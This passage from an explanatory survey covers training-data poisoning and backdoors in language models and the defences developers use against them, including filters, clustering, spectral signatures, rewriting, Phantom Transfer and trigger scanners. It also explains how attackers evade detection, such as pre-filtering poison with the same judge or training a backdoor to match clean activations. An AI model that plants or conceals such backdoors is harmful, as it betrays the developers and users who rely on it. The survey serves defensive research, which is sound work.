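Attackers can also target later stages of development. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), an article from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses poisoned post-training datasets and poisoned checkpoints that can make a coding agent run an attacker's code.

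### Poisoning outside the laboratory

There is good evidence that people are trying to poison AI systems, through Poison Fountain and other efforts. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. According to AdNews, coordinated groups once got the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary.

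That episode is weak evidence of successful training-data poisoning. A search summary normally draws on pages that the search engine has just found, so it can repeat a false post that no model has trained on. Tay's corruption did involve learning, but the damage was obvious within a day, and neither case involved a hidden trigger.

None of these studies or news reports provides evidence of a working backdoor in a commercial language model, which would be much more serious. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Microsoft has also shown that someone could create a backdoor by making small changes directly to a model's parameters. The company said it had not seen anyone use this technique (Kobie, 2026, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*).

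The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Ordinary tests miss backdoors and outsiders can't search the training data of closed models, so an attack may have succeeded without anyone noticing.

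## Filtering poisoned examples out of a dataset

Ordinary tests of a finished model miss backdoors, so developers have good reason to look for poisoned examples in the training data. They usually can't search for the trigger, because only the attacker knows it. Detectors instead flag examples that are unusual in some way, and each kind of detector works only on poison that is unusual in the way it measures.

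### Counting words and asking a judge

The simplest detector compares how often each word appears in the suspect dataset and in a trusted reference dataset, then flags examples containing words with a very high ratio. If a word appears 200 times in 50,000 suspect examples but only twice in 50,000 reference examples, the ratio is 100, and the examples containing it are worth checking. This method works if the trigger or the planted answer contains words that are rare elsewhere, and if the reference dataset is clean and covers similar subjects. Harmless words, such as the name of a newly launched product, can also have a high ratio.

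Word tests have little to detect when the trigger is a writing style. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, ONION, which deletes surprising words from a model's inputs. Attacks with a style trigger still succeeded 92.6% to 99.3% of the time on four question-answering datasets. When the trigger was made of rare inserted words, the success rate varied widely, from 5.9% to 96.4%.

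A developer can have a language model read the examples and flag those that look malicious. The developer can describe a known attack to the model, or first have it read a sample and list suspicious themes. This method can catch bad advice written entirely in common words, which word counts can't. But it only works when the text contains something visibly suspicious, and running it on a whole pretraining corpus takes far more computation than counting words.

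Both detectors do well against conventional poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested them on a dataset whose trigger was an odd invented word, and both found every poisoned example. The word test flagged no clean examples, and the judge flagged 6% of them. On another dataset, of apparently innocent text about Israeli dishes, the word test found none of the poisoned examples, while a judge given a description of the attack found all of them.

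### Activation clustering

Other detectors use a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an input before it gives an answer. One such list serves as the network's representation of the input, and inputs that the network handles in similar ways have similar representations.

The street-sign classifier in *BadNets* labelled both real speed limit signs and stop signs with the sticker as "speed limit", but for different reasons. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) used this difference to find the poisoned examples. Its method trains a model on the untrusted data, runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. Then, for each label, it compresses the activations to ten numbers per example and divides the examples into two clusters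 by similarity.

The procedure produces two clusters even when the label is clean, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Their relative size is a clue, because clean labels tended to split fairly evenly and a label with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. But one clean label split 70 to 30, almost the same as a label with 30% poison, which split 71 to 29. A more reliable check is to remove one cluster, train a new model on the rest, and see how it classifies the removed examples. If it classifies most of the removed examples labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, they are probably poison. However, each check requires another training run.

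In a collection of handwritten digits with 10% poison, the method separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, while clustering the raw images was only 58.6% accurate. The method needs a trained model because the poison stands out only after the model has learned to respond to the trigger. The method also worked perfectly on film reviews with 10% poison in the negative class.

These results depend on the poisoned examples forming their own cluster. Chen and colleagues also proposed a faster check, a score for how well two clusters fit the data, but *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found this score very sensitive to the dataset and the type of network. The method is also harder to apply to pretraining text, because documents from the web have no labels to sort by, and a few hundred poisoned ones among millions would hardly affect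 where the program draws the line between two clusters.

### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for a direction in the representations instead of a cluster. Their method has five steps for each label.

1. Train a model on the untrusted data and compute the representation $R(x)$ of every example $x$ with that label.
2. Centre the representations by subtracting their average, $\bar R$, from each one.
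3. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred representations vary most.
4. Give every example the score $\tau(x)=\big((R(x)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$, the square of its distance from the average along $v$.
5. Drop the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

In an invented example, a label has 95 clean images and five poisoned ones. After centring, the clean images lie between −2 and 1 along $v$, and the poisoned ones between 9 and 10. Squaring these values gives scores of at most 4 for the clean images and at least 81 for the poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues dropped 1.5 times as many examples as they thought an attacker could have poisoned. A developer who estimated five would drop the seven highest-scoring images, which are the five poisoned ones and two clean ones.

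The scores separate this well only if the poison causes much of the variation along $v$. Tran and colleagues argue that it usually does, because a trigger predicts the (false) label so strongly that the model learns to amplify it during training. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 images per label, after adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In most tests the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In one of the worst tests, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained model misclassified only 2.0% of images with the trigger, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data.

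They also proved when the method is sure to work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the examples, and let $\sigma$ be an upper limit on the standard deviation of the clean and the poisoned representations in any direction. Dropping the highest scores removes nearly all the poison if the averages of the two groups, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mu_{\text{poison}}$, are far enough apart:

$$\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

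The guarantee weakens quickly as poisoned examples become rarer. The required distance is about 11 standard deviations when 5% of the examples are poisoned, but about 2,450 when only one in a million is. The method may still work at shorter distances.

An attacker can also try to keep the two groups close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images whose representations resemble those of clean images with the same label. The paper reports tests of the spectral method on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The method was set to flag 135 images, and in most tests none of those was poisoned.

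### Scoring each example by its gradient

Clustering and spectral signatures compare examples with one another, so they can fail when poison is very rare or when it is the majority. GradSentry, the method that Zhao and colleagues proposed in May 2026, gives each example in a fine-tuning dataset a score of its own. It computes the example's gradient, which is the set of parameter adjustments that would make the example's answer more probable. For the model's last layer, this gradient is a large table of numbers, and a standard technique breaks it down into separate directions of change. If $p_j$ is the share of the gradient's strength in direction $j$, the score over the 16 strongest directions is

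$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j.$$

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples usually score higher. They argue that a clean example mostly strengthens what the model already does, while a poisoned one also has to connect a trigger with an unrelated response. The software plots all the scores and puts the cut-off in the valley between the low and high groups.

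GradSentry found every poisoned example in tests on four datasets with four kinds of trigger and 10% poison, and the backdoor never worked afterwards. It also flagged a lot of clean data. On one dataset, more than 40% of the flagged examples were clean, based on an F1 score of about 70–73% with perfect recall. Every attack in these tests planted the same conspicuous answer, an invitation to click on a malicious link. Poison that teaches the model to give subtly bad advice might leave a much weaker trace.

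Each example took 20–50 milliseconds with a 7-billion-parameter model. That is fast enough for fine-tuning data, but a corpus of 260 million documents would take two to five months on the same hardware, even if the documents were as short as these questions and answers.

### When one document in a million is poisoned

The tests of all these detectors used far more poison than an outsider could easily plant in pretraining data. In a more realistic case, an attacker plants 250 poisoned documents, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, in a corpus of 260 million documents. That is about the size of their largest corpus if documents average 1,000 tokens. The developer's filter has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

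| | Poisoned documents | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filter discards | about 237 | 2.6 million |
| Filter keeps | about 13 | 257.4 million |

Only about one in 11,000 of the discarded documents is poisoned. Nobody is likely to check them by hand, since one person reading a document a minute would need more than 20 years of full-time work. The developer could accept the loss, since the rules for Olmo 3 already discard most web pages and another 1% hardly matters, unless the false positives are concentrated in a useful subject such as computer security.

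This filter would probably stop an attacker who didn't know about it. About 13 poisoned documents would remain, and even 100 were too few in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But an attacker who knows the recall $r$ can allow for it. To get $n$ documents past the filter, the attacker has to plant about

$$N=\frac{n}{1-r}.$$

For 250 documents and 95% recall, $N$ is 5,000. Raising recall to 99% would make the attacker plant five times as many documents, or 25,000, and 99.9% would raise the number to 250,000. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, an attacker would have to try nearly four million web pages to get 5,000 documents into a corpus, compared with 190,000 pages for 250 documents.

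The formula treats the filter's misses as random, but attackers who can test documents on the filter in advance might again need only 250. They can also choose a form of poison with few features a filter could recognise. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned documents written as ordinary technical prose were more effective than those imitating chat transcripts, whose formatting a filter could look for.

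### Voting among separately trained models

Another approach limits the damage poisoned examples can do, without trying to find them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divided a training set into separate slices, trained one classifier on each, and had the classifiers vote on every new input. A hash of each example's content determines its slice, so adding or removing one example doesn't move the others. An attacker who inserts or deletes one example therefore affects only one classifier and changes at most one vote.

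Suppose 50 classifiers vote 35 to 15 that a sign says "stop". In the worst case, nine inserted or deleted examples change nine votes, and "stop" still wins by 26 to 24. A tenth could produce a tie, which the tie-breaking rule would decide. Replacing an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the result is guaranteed against only four replacements. This guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data.

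Accuracy falls because each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. The table gives results for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The last column is the number of insertions and deletions that at least half of the test images could withstand.

| Classifiers | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Guarantee for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
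| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The ordinary classifiers that Tran and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 were about 92–93% accurate, though they used a different kind of network. For most uses, protection against nine images in 50,000 isn't worth losing more than 20 points of accuracy. Voting works better on easier tasks. With 1,200 classifiers for handwritten digits, the vote was 95.9% accurate, and its result for half the images could withstand 448 changes. Voting also works better for a developer who trusts the images but not the people who label them, because every classifier can then learn from all the images. In that case, 1,000 classifiers were 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the result for half the images could withstand 392 wrong labels.

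*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extended the method, but any scheme of this kind is hard to apply to large language models. If each model trained on a separate slice of the data, a developer would need at least 500 models, nearly all in agreement, to guarantee an answer against 250 inserted documents. With a 260-billion-token corpus, each model would learn from about half a billion tokens, too few for a capable model. Two unpoisoned models also rarely write the same paragraph, so the developer would need a way to count votes on free text.

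### Rewriting everything

Developers can also have a language model rewrite every example, in the hope of removing triggers and malicious content without having to identify which examples are poisoned. Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this on fine-tuning data in *Be Kind, Rewrite*. For each training example, their software finds similar examples in a collection known to be harmless. It gives these to the rewriting model along with the original and an instruction to produce a safe version. The new model then trains only on the rewritten data.

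They tested five kinds of backdoor on four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% |
| Rewriting with safety instructions only | 40.2% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% |
| CleanGen, which filters words as the finished model writes | 49.0% |
| CROW, which changes the fine-tuning procedure | 68.6% |

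Rewriting with harmless examples was the best of these on average, but the backdoors still worked nearly a third of the time. The rate ranged from 16.5% for one model to 44.6% for another. Halloran and Bhatt also proved that, under their assumptions, the harmless examples make a safe rewrite more likely, but they didn't prove by how much, so the measurements matter more.

Rewriting also helped against poisoned examples without a trigger. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2.1% of malicious test requests before fine-tuning and 72.0% after fine-tuning on data in which 2% of the examples were harmful. When the data was rewritten first, the model complied with 33.4%.

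In a timing test on one model, rewriting the data once before five passes of fine-tuning increased the total run time by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. The percentage increase would probably be larger in pretraining, because a pretraining run goes through most documents only once or a few times.

Rewriting avoids false positives, but it alters every clean example as well. Halloran and Bhatt checked for damage by rewriting a clean dataset and training the four models on it. Average scores on seven benchmarks stayed the same or rose by up to 2.4 points. Most of those tests are multiple-choice, so they might not show whether the rewriting model had introduced factual errors or removed useful detail about sensitive subjects.

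### Subliminal learning

Rewriting can remove a strange phrase or a harmful instruction, but it is less clear what it can do when the poison isn't in any particular phrase. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect of this kind, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to favour something, such as an animal, while it continued lists of numbers, and then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that a student whose teacher favoured cats sometimes came to favour them too, although its training data mentioned no animals.

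Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. If the student starts with the same parameters as the teacher, a small enough training step on any text the teacher writes, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. This matters because developers often train new models on text from older ones. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, give the example of a politically biased model that passes on its bias through computer code.

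Models can also pass on preferences through ordinary sentences. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that student models picked up preferences from faithful paraphrases, although a keyword search found no sign of those preferences in the text. The effect persisted even when the text's meaning contradicted the preference.

Phantom Transfer, which Draganov and colleagues first described in February 2026, works between unrelated models. The original effect seemed to need closely related models, which reassured developers. When researchers trained a Qwen model on text from GPT-4o, hardly anything carried over.

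### Phantom Transfer

In the study's scenario, an AI company fine-tunes a model on a dataset of questions and answers. The dataset appears to teach the model to give short answers, and it does. But the attacker generated the answers with a model instructed to favour a certain person, country or religion, then removed every answer that seemed to reveal that preference. The company may screen the data however it likes before training.

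Draganov and colleagues used four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. After fine-tuning, they asked each model roughly 50 questions about its favourites in the target's category and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean short answers almost never named it.

The study tested 11 treatments of the data, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Some of the others gave the defender far more information than a real company would have. One judge received a full description of the attack, including the target. A word test compared the data with a clean version of the same dataset. A classifier was trained on examples of the actual poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named each target after each treatment, in per cent.

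| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Word test, general reference data | 72 | 84 | 59 | 36 |
| Word test, clean version of the dataset | 68 | 84 | 57 | 34 |
| Judge without knowledge of the attack | 74 | 62 | 47 | 34 |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
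| Activation clustering | 56 | 64 | 49 | 30 |
| Spectral signatures | 72 | 78 | 65 | 36 |
| SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures | 56 | 82 | 57 | 36 |
| Isolation forest, a general outlier detector | 50 | 68 | 76 | 32 |
| Classifier trained on the actual poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

Each figure is based on only about 50 questions, so differences of around ten points may be chance. Even so, none of the treatments stopped the attack for all four targets. On this model, paraphrasing cut the rate by half or more for three targets, which is more than the "marginal reductions" the researchers describe. It was less effective on the larger GPT-4.1, which still named Reagan 60% of the time, down from 80%.

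### Why the filters and paraphrases failed

The filters found poisoned examples about as well as random flagging would have. The word tests flagged between 4% and 5.4% of the poisoned examples, and the judge with the full description flagged between 1.4% and 5.8%. On clean data, the general word test flagged 3.6% of examples and the uninformed judge flagged 7.8%. The word tests mostly picked up irrelevant features such as the formatting of computer code.

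One reason is that the attacker had already used a similar filter. Draganov and colleagues ran a judge over the data three times while preparing it, and discarded any answer in which the judge detected a preference. The defending judge was the same model, so most of the poisoned examples left for it to detect were ones it had already missed. The test was fair, because a real attacker could filter the data in the same way. Judges did much better when the poisoned answers contained a detectable pattern. Given the key to two kinds of coded answers from earlier research, a judge found all 1,035 coded examples in each test and flagged no ordinary ones.

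The other reason is that most of the poisoned answers contain nothing objectionable. One converts a temperature correctly and another says what an API is. A few give slight hints. The informed judge removed one answer from the pro-UK dataset, a list of things people forget when planning a party, probably because it used the British term "bin liners". The paraphrase changed this to "trash bags" but kept the same three items. Paraphrasing changes an answer's wording but mostly keeps its choice of what to mention.

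Draganov and colleagues suspect that this choice carries the signal. Models may learn during pretraining that certain habits of wording and framing go with certain people or places, and a student may pick up many faint hints of these associations from thousands of answers. This would explain why the attack transfers between model families, and why it worked better with open-ended requests, such as those for stories, than with questions with one right answer. It is still a guess, since nobody has identified the features responsible. When the researchers pushed a teacher towards a preference by altering its activations, its answers stated the preference openly, yet students mostly learned it less well, which is hard to reconcile with any simple explanation.

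The failure of the four detectors that use representations is less informative. Activation clustering and spectral signatures were designed to find a poisoned minority among clean examples, but every example in these datasets was poisoned. Both methods also rely on training a model on the suspect data to make the poison detectable, whereas the study took its representations from a general-purpose text model.

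### How much of the data the attacker needs

Phantom Transfer requires an attacker to control much more of the data than the simple backdoors studied by Souly and colleagues do. In tests that mixed clean and poisoned answers, success depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 was about as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. A version with a trigger also worked and survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing, but half of its training data was poisoned.

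A company that sells fine-tuning data could achieve such a share, as could anyone who tampers with the model that generates the data, but someone posting comments on web pages could hardly do so. For this kind of attack, checking who produced a dataset, and with which model, is probably more useful than reading the examples. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining such checks with audits after training.

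The attack has also only been shown to teach preferences, such as favouring Reagan when asked for a favourite president. The study didn't test whether harmful skills or actions, such as inserting security flaws into code, carry over in the same way. The attack's strength was also unpredictable. With the same pro-Reagan data, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Gemma 4 12B only 6%. The study tested supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, and didn't measure whether human reviewers would notice anything.

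### Looking for traits in the parameter changes

Detectors that measure how data changes a model may work better than detectors that examine only the data's content. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) gave a teacher model preferences by altering its activations directly. They found that the gradients of the teacher's text were correlated with the alteration, even though the text looked unrelated to it.

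Egan and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require the developer to know what preference to look for. The suspect teacher generates several datasets on different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each. The skills that the copies learn differ from task to task, but a hidden preference should change all of them in much the same way. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the parameters and $S$ measures how the changes vary between copies, the method estimates the direction of the preference as

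$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ gives less weight to changes that vary a lot and more weight to consistent ones. The developer can then exaggerate the change along $\hat u$ to see which new topics appear in the model's output, or remove the change. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the method identified hidden preferences for animals and suppressed them with almost no loss of task performance.

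The method suits a company that wants to check its own teacher model before using it to train others. It is less suitable for a dataset from a stranger, because the developer can't generate more data with the stranger's model. It also relies on the teacher and student sharing a base model, which Phantom Transfer does not require.

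## Examining a finished model for a backdoor

Many organisations download or buy a finished model without seeing its training data, so they can inspect only its parameters. Developers who filtered their data may also want a second check, and Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing models after training to look for attacks like Phantom Transfer. A backdoored model behaves normally until somebody supplies the trigger, so most audits try to work out the trigger from the model itself.

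### Neural Cleanse

An early method of this kind was Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. It relies on a side effect of backdoors. Making a clean street-sign classifier read every sign as "speed limit" takes a large change to each picture, but if the classifier has a sticker backdoor, a change the size of the sticker is enough. For each label $t$, the software searches for a mask $m$, which selects the pixels to change, and a pattern $\Delta$ to put there:

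$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x \text{loss}\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term pushes the classifier $f$ to give every altered image the label $t$, and the second keeps the altered area small. The software then compares the areas for the different labels. If nine labels need about 100 pixels each and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth is probably the attacker's target, and the pattern found for it resembles the trigger.

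This search is practical because a classifier has a short list of labels and software can adjust pixels gradually. A language model has no such list, and its input consists of separate tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) points out that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. At that size, there are more than $10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers.

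### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues narrowed the search for triggers by getting the model to output candidates. They found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned training examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often produces text it memorised in fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
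2. It groups similar outputs, picks out short strings that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary questions, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious sequences on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

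The score in the third step has three parts:

$$L(x)=\gamma A(x)+\delta H(x)+\zeta D(x)$$

$A$ measures attention, which determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In the poisoned models, the tokens of a trigger attended to one another, but the tokens of the question after it attended to them very little. $H$ is the average entropy of the model's output, $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$ for each token it writes. Entropy is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when only one is, so a trigger with a fixed response brings it close to zero. $D$ measures how probable the model's usual answer remains after the candidate sequence. A real trigger should make all three low. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ balance the three terms, and extra penalties exclude sequences that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.

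The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that moving the trigger within a prompt made little difference, and that some alternative words also activated the backdoor.

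The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner detected five. In one of those five, it found a sequence that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Most misses occurred because the trigger was not among the recurring strings or the ten best candidates.

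The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. A public repository that screens thousands of uploads would need a much more precise estimate.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two competing scanners on poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Their own scanner detected 83% of these models. BAIT, which reconstructs the attacker's fixed output instead of the trigger, detected 77%, and ICLScan detected 42% even though they gave it the exact output to search for. The lead over BAIT is small, but BAIT can't scan for backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code.

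Microsoft lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft recommends it as one check among several. All the test backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning, and a model may not reproduce a few hundred documents from pretraining as readily as fine-tuning data, especially after long post-training. An attacker who knows about the scanner could also train the backdoor not to activate on inexact versions of the trigger, or use a trigger that has no fixed wording.

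### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that contains about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The auditor knows which behaviour to worry about, such as a model that stops refusing harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger and has no training data or clean version of the model. Some triggers are single tokens or phrases, while others are a subject, a writing style or any mention of a certain person.

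The researchers first used gradient-based methods to build a short string that would cause the unwanted behaviour. These methods found ordinary jailbreaks but never a planted trigger, because many strings can make a model comply and the search does not favour the attacker's.

A simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often each one produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

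The test doesn't fully support Hughes and colleagues' conclusion that this ranking recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, because they added the trigger to the list of candidates themselves. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could try the whole vocabulary to look for a single token, but searching for a phrase would be much harder, because 24,000 tokens make 576 million pairs, and each pair would need testing on many prompts. The researchers also inserted the candidates at the position used in training, which an auditor would have to guess.

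Some models also failed so easily that the ranking was of little use. On one Qwen model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens made it call harmful prompts safe. On another Qwen model, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That is a fair reason not to deploy it, though careless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without any attacker.

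The researchers tried to separate triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly small changes in the input affect the link between the model's parameters and its refusal behaviour. Planted triggers usually reduced this measure by at least 20%, while most other successful tokens did not. An auditor could use this to shorten a list of suspected triggers, but not to find a trigger missing from the list.

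The backdoors also slightly affected results on ordinary tests. Scores on a truthfulness benchmark differed by up to 10 percentage points from those of a clean model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. They were lower for backdoors that suppress refusals and higher for those that change the model's tone about a subject or person. The auditor in the study's scenario has no such clean model for comparison, so a shift like this would be hard to recognise.

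### Comparing a suspect with a reference model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether backdoored models always reveal their poisoned training data as readily as Microsoft's scanner requires. They had trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. When they let it generate 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. They used one sampling setting rather than the scanner's 510 and stopped after 30 tokens, which weakens the result as evidence against the scanner. But it suggests that a trigger defined by its meaning, with no fixed string to memorise, is much harder to extract.

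Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, doesn't depend on leaks. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and measures how far apart their activations are, adding up the distance over all layers:

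$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\lVert h_l^{\text{reference}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\rVert$$

A high score means the suspect processes the prompt in a way the reference did not learn. This can happen even if the prompt only resembles the trigger, which helps an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts on everyday subjects. For the Voldemort model, questions about Harry Potter and expressions of obsession with other fictional worlds stood out, although neither activates the backdoor. Another model favoured redistributing wealth only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. The method flagged prompts related to each half of that condition separately.

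On prompts containing the real triggers, all eight backdoored models scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal on a variant of the score that compares directions. An auditor without the trigger has to rely on weaker signals from related subjects, but a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters has no related subjects. In two models with such triggers, the groups that stood out were requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and similar crimes. This suggested tampering with the models' refusals but didn't reveal the triggers.

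The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows the method and trains the Voldemort model with a penalty meant to keep its activations close to those of the public model. The table shows the results of applying this penalty to both ordinary prompts and near misses.

| Strength of penalty | Responses to real triggers | Responses to other prompts | Rank of the Harry Potter group (of 518) |
|---|---|---|---|
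| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it. That held in this test, but a backdoor that works about half the time is still dangerous, and an auditor who reads only the top ten or twenty groups would miss one ranked 31st. The researchers tested only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

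The choice of reference model also matters. The triggers in two Qwen models stood out by roughly 7 to 10 standard deviations when the researchers used another Qwen model as the reference, and by 3 to 4 when they used a Llama model. Every suspect model in the study had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. A few of the 518 groups were deliberately close to a trigger, so a general collection of prompts might give fewer clues.

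### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts something about the input or the model's next action. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built probes for the models from *Sleeper Agents*, which behaved badly when a prompt indicated a certain year. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how these probes work. The researchers chose a direction $u_l$ in the activations of layer $l$, using contrasting texts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probe's score for a prompt $x$ is then

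$$\langle h_l(x),u_l\rangle,$$

which measures how far the activations $h_l(x)$ at the last token point in that direction. High scores identified the prompts that were about to set off the backdoor.

A probe needs little computation, so it could monitor every request to a deployed model. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2026) proposes another check during use, which looks for words that dominate both attention and gradients in small text classifiers. But neither kind of monitor is much help before release. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a probe can react to a backdoor only when a prompt activates it, and an auditor usually has no such prompt.

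Probes can also lose accuracy when their designers have no examples of triggered prompts. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) compared two types of probe on models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. It measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A probe trained on labelled examples had an AUC of 1.0, and two attempts to hide the backdoor from it failed. A spectral probe, which used no labels, reached 0.992 while the model was still learning the backdoor but fell to 0.587 after the model had fully learned it. The direction of greatest variation, which such methods treat as a sign of poison, now reflected the ordinary difference between the task's two answers.

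An audit can also miss a trigger by examining the wrong part of a model's activations. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Earlier work on one of these models had found that the trigger's signal travelled through a part of the activations that ordinary language probes missed. Antoun and colleagues broke the activations down into thousands of simpler features and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off many of those features did not stop the language change. An accurate detector therefore doesn't necessarily show a developer which part of the model to repair.

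Researchers have also tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to the model's activations that produce the behaviour, then interpreted those changes to guess the condition that normally causes it. This worked for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Hughes and colleagues couldn't recover backdoors from the internal directions associated with refusal or tone.

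A detector with high accuracy on a standard benchmark may also fail to find other backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues) varied how the backdoors were planted and found that detection depended heavily on how intensively the model had been trained on the poisoned data. An attacker chooses that intensity, so a detector needs testing on weakly and heavily trained backdoors as well as typical ones.

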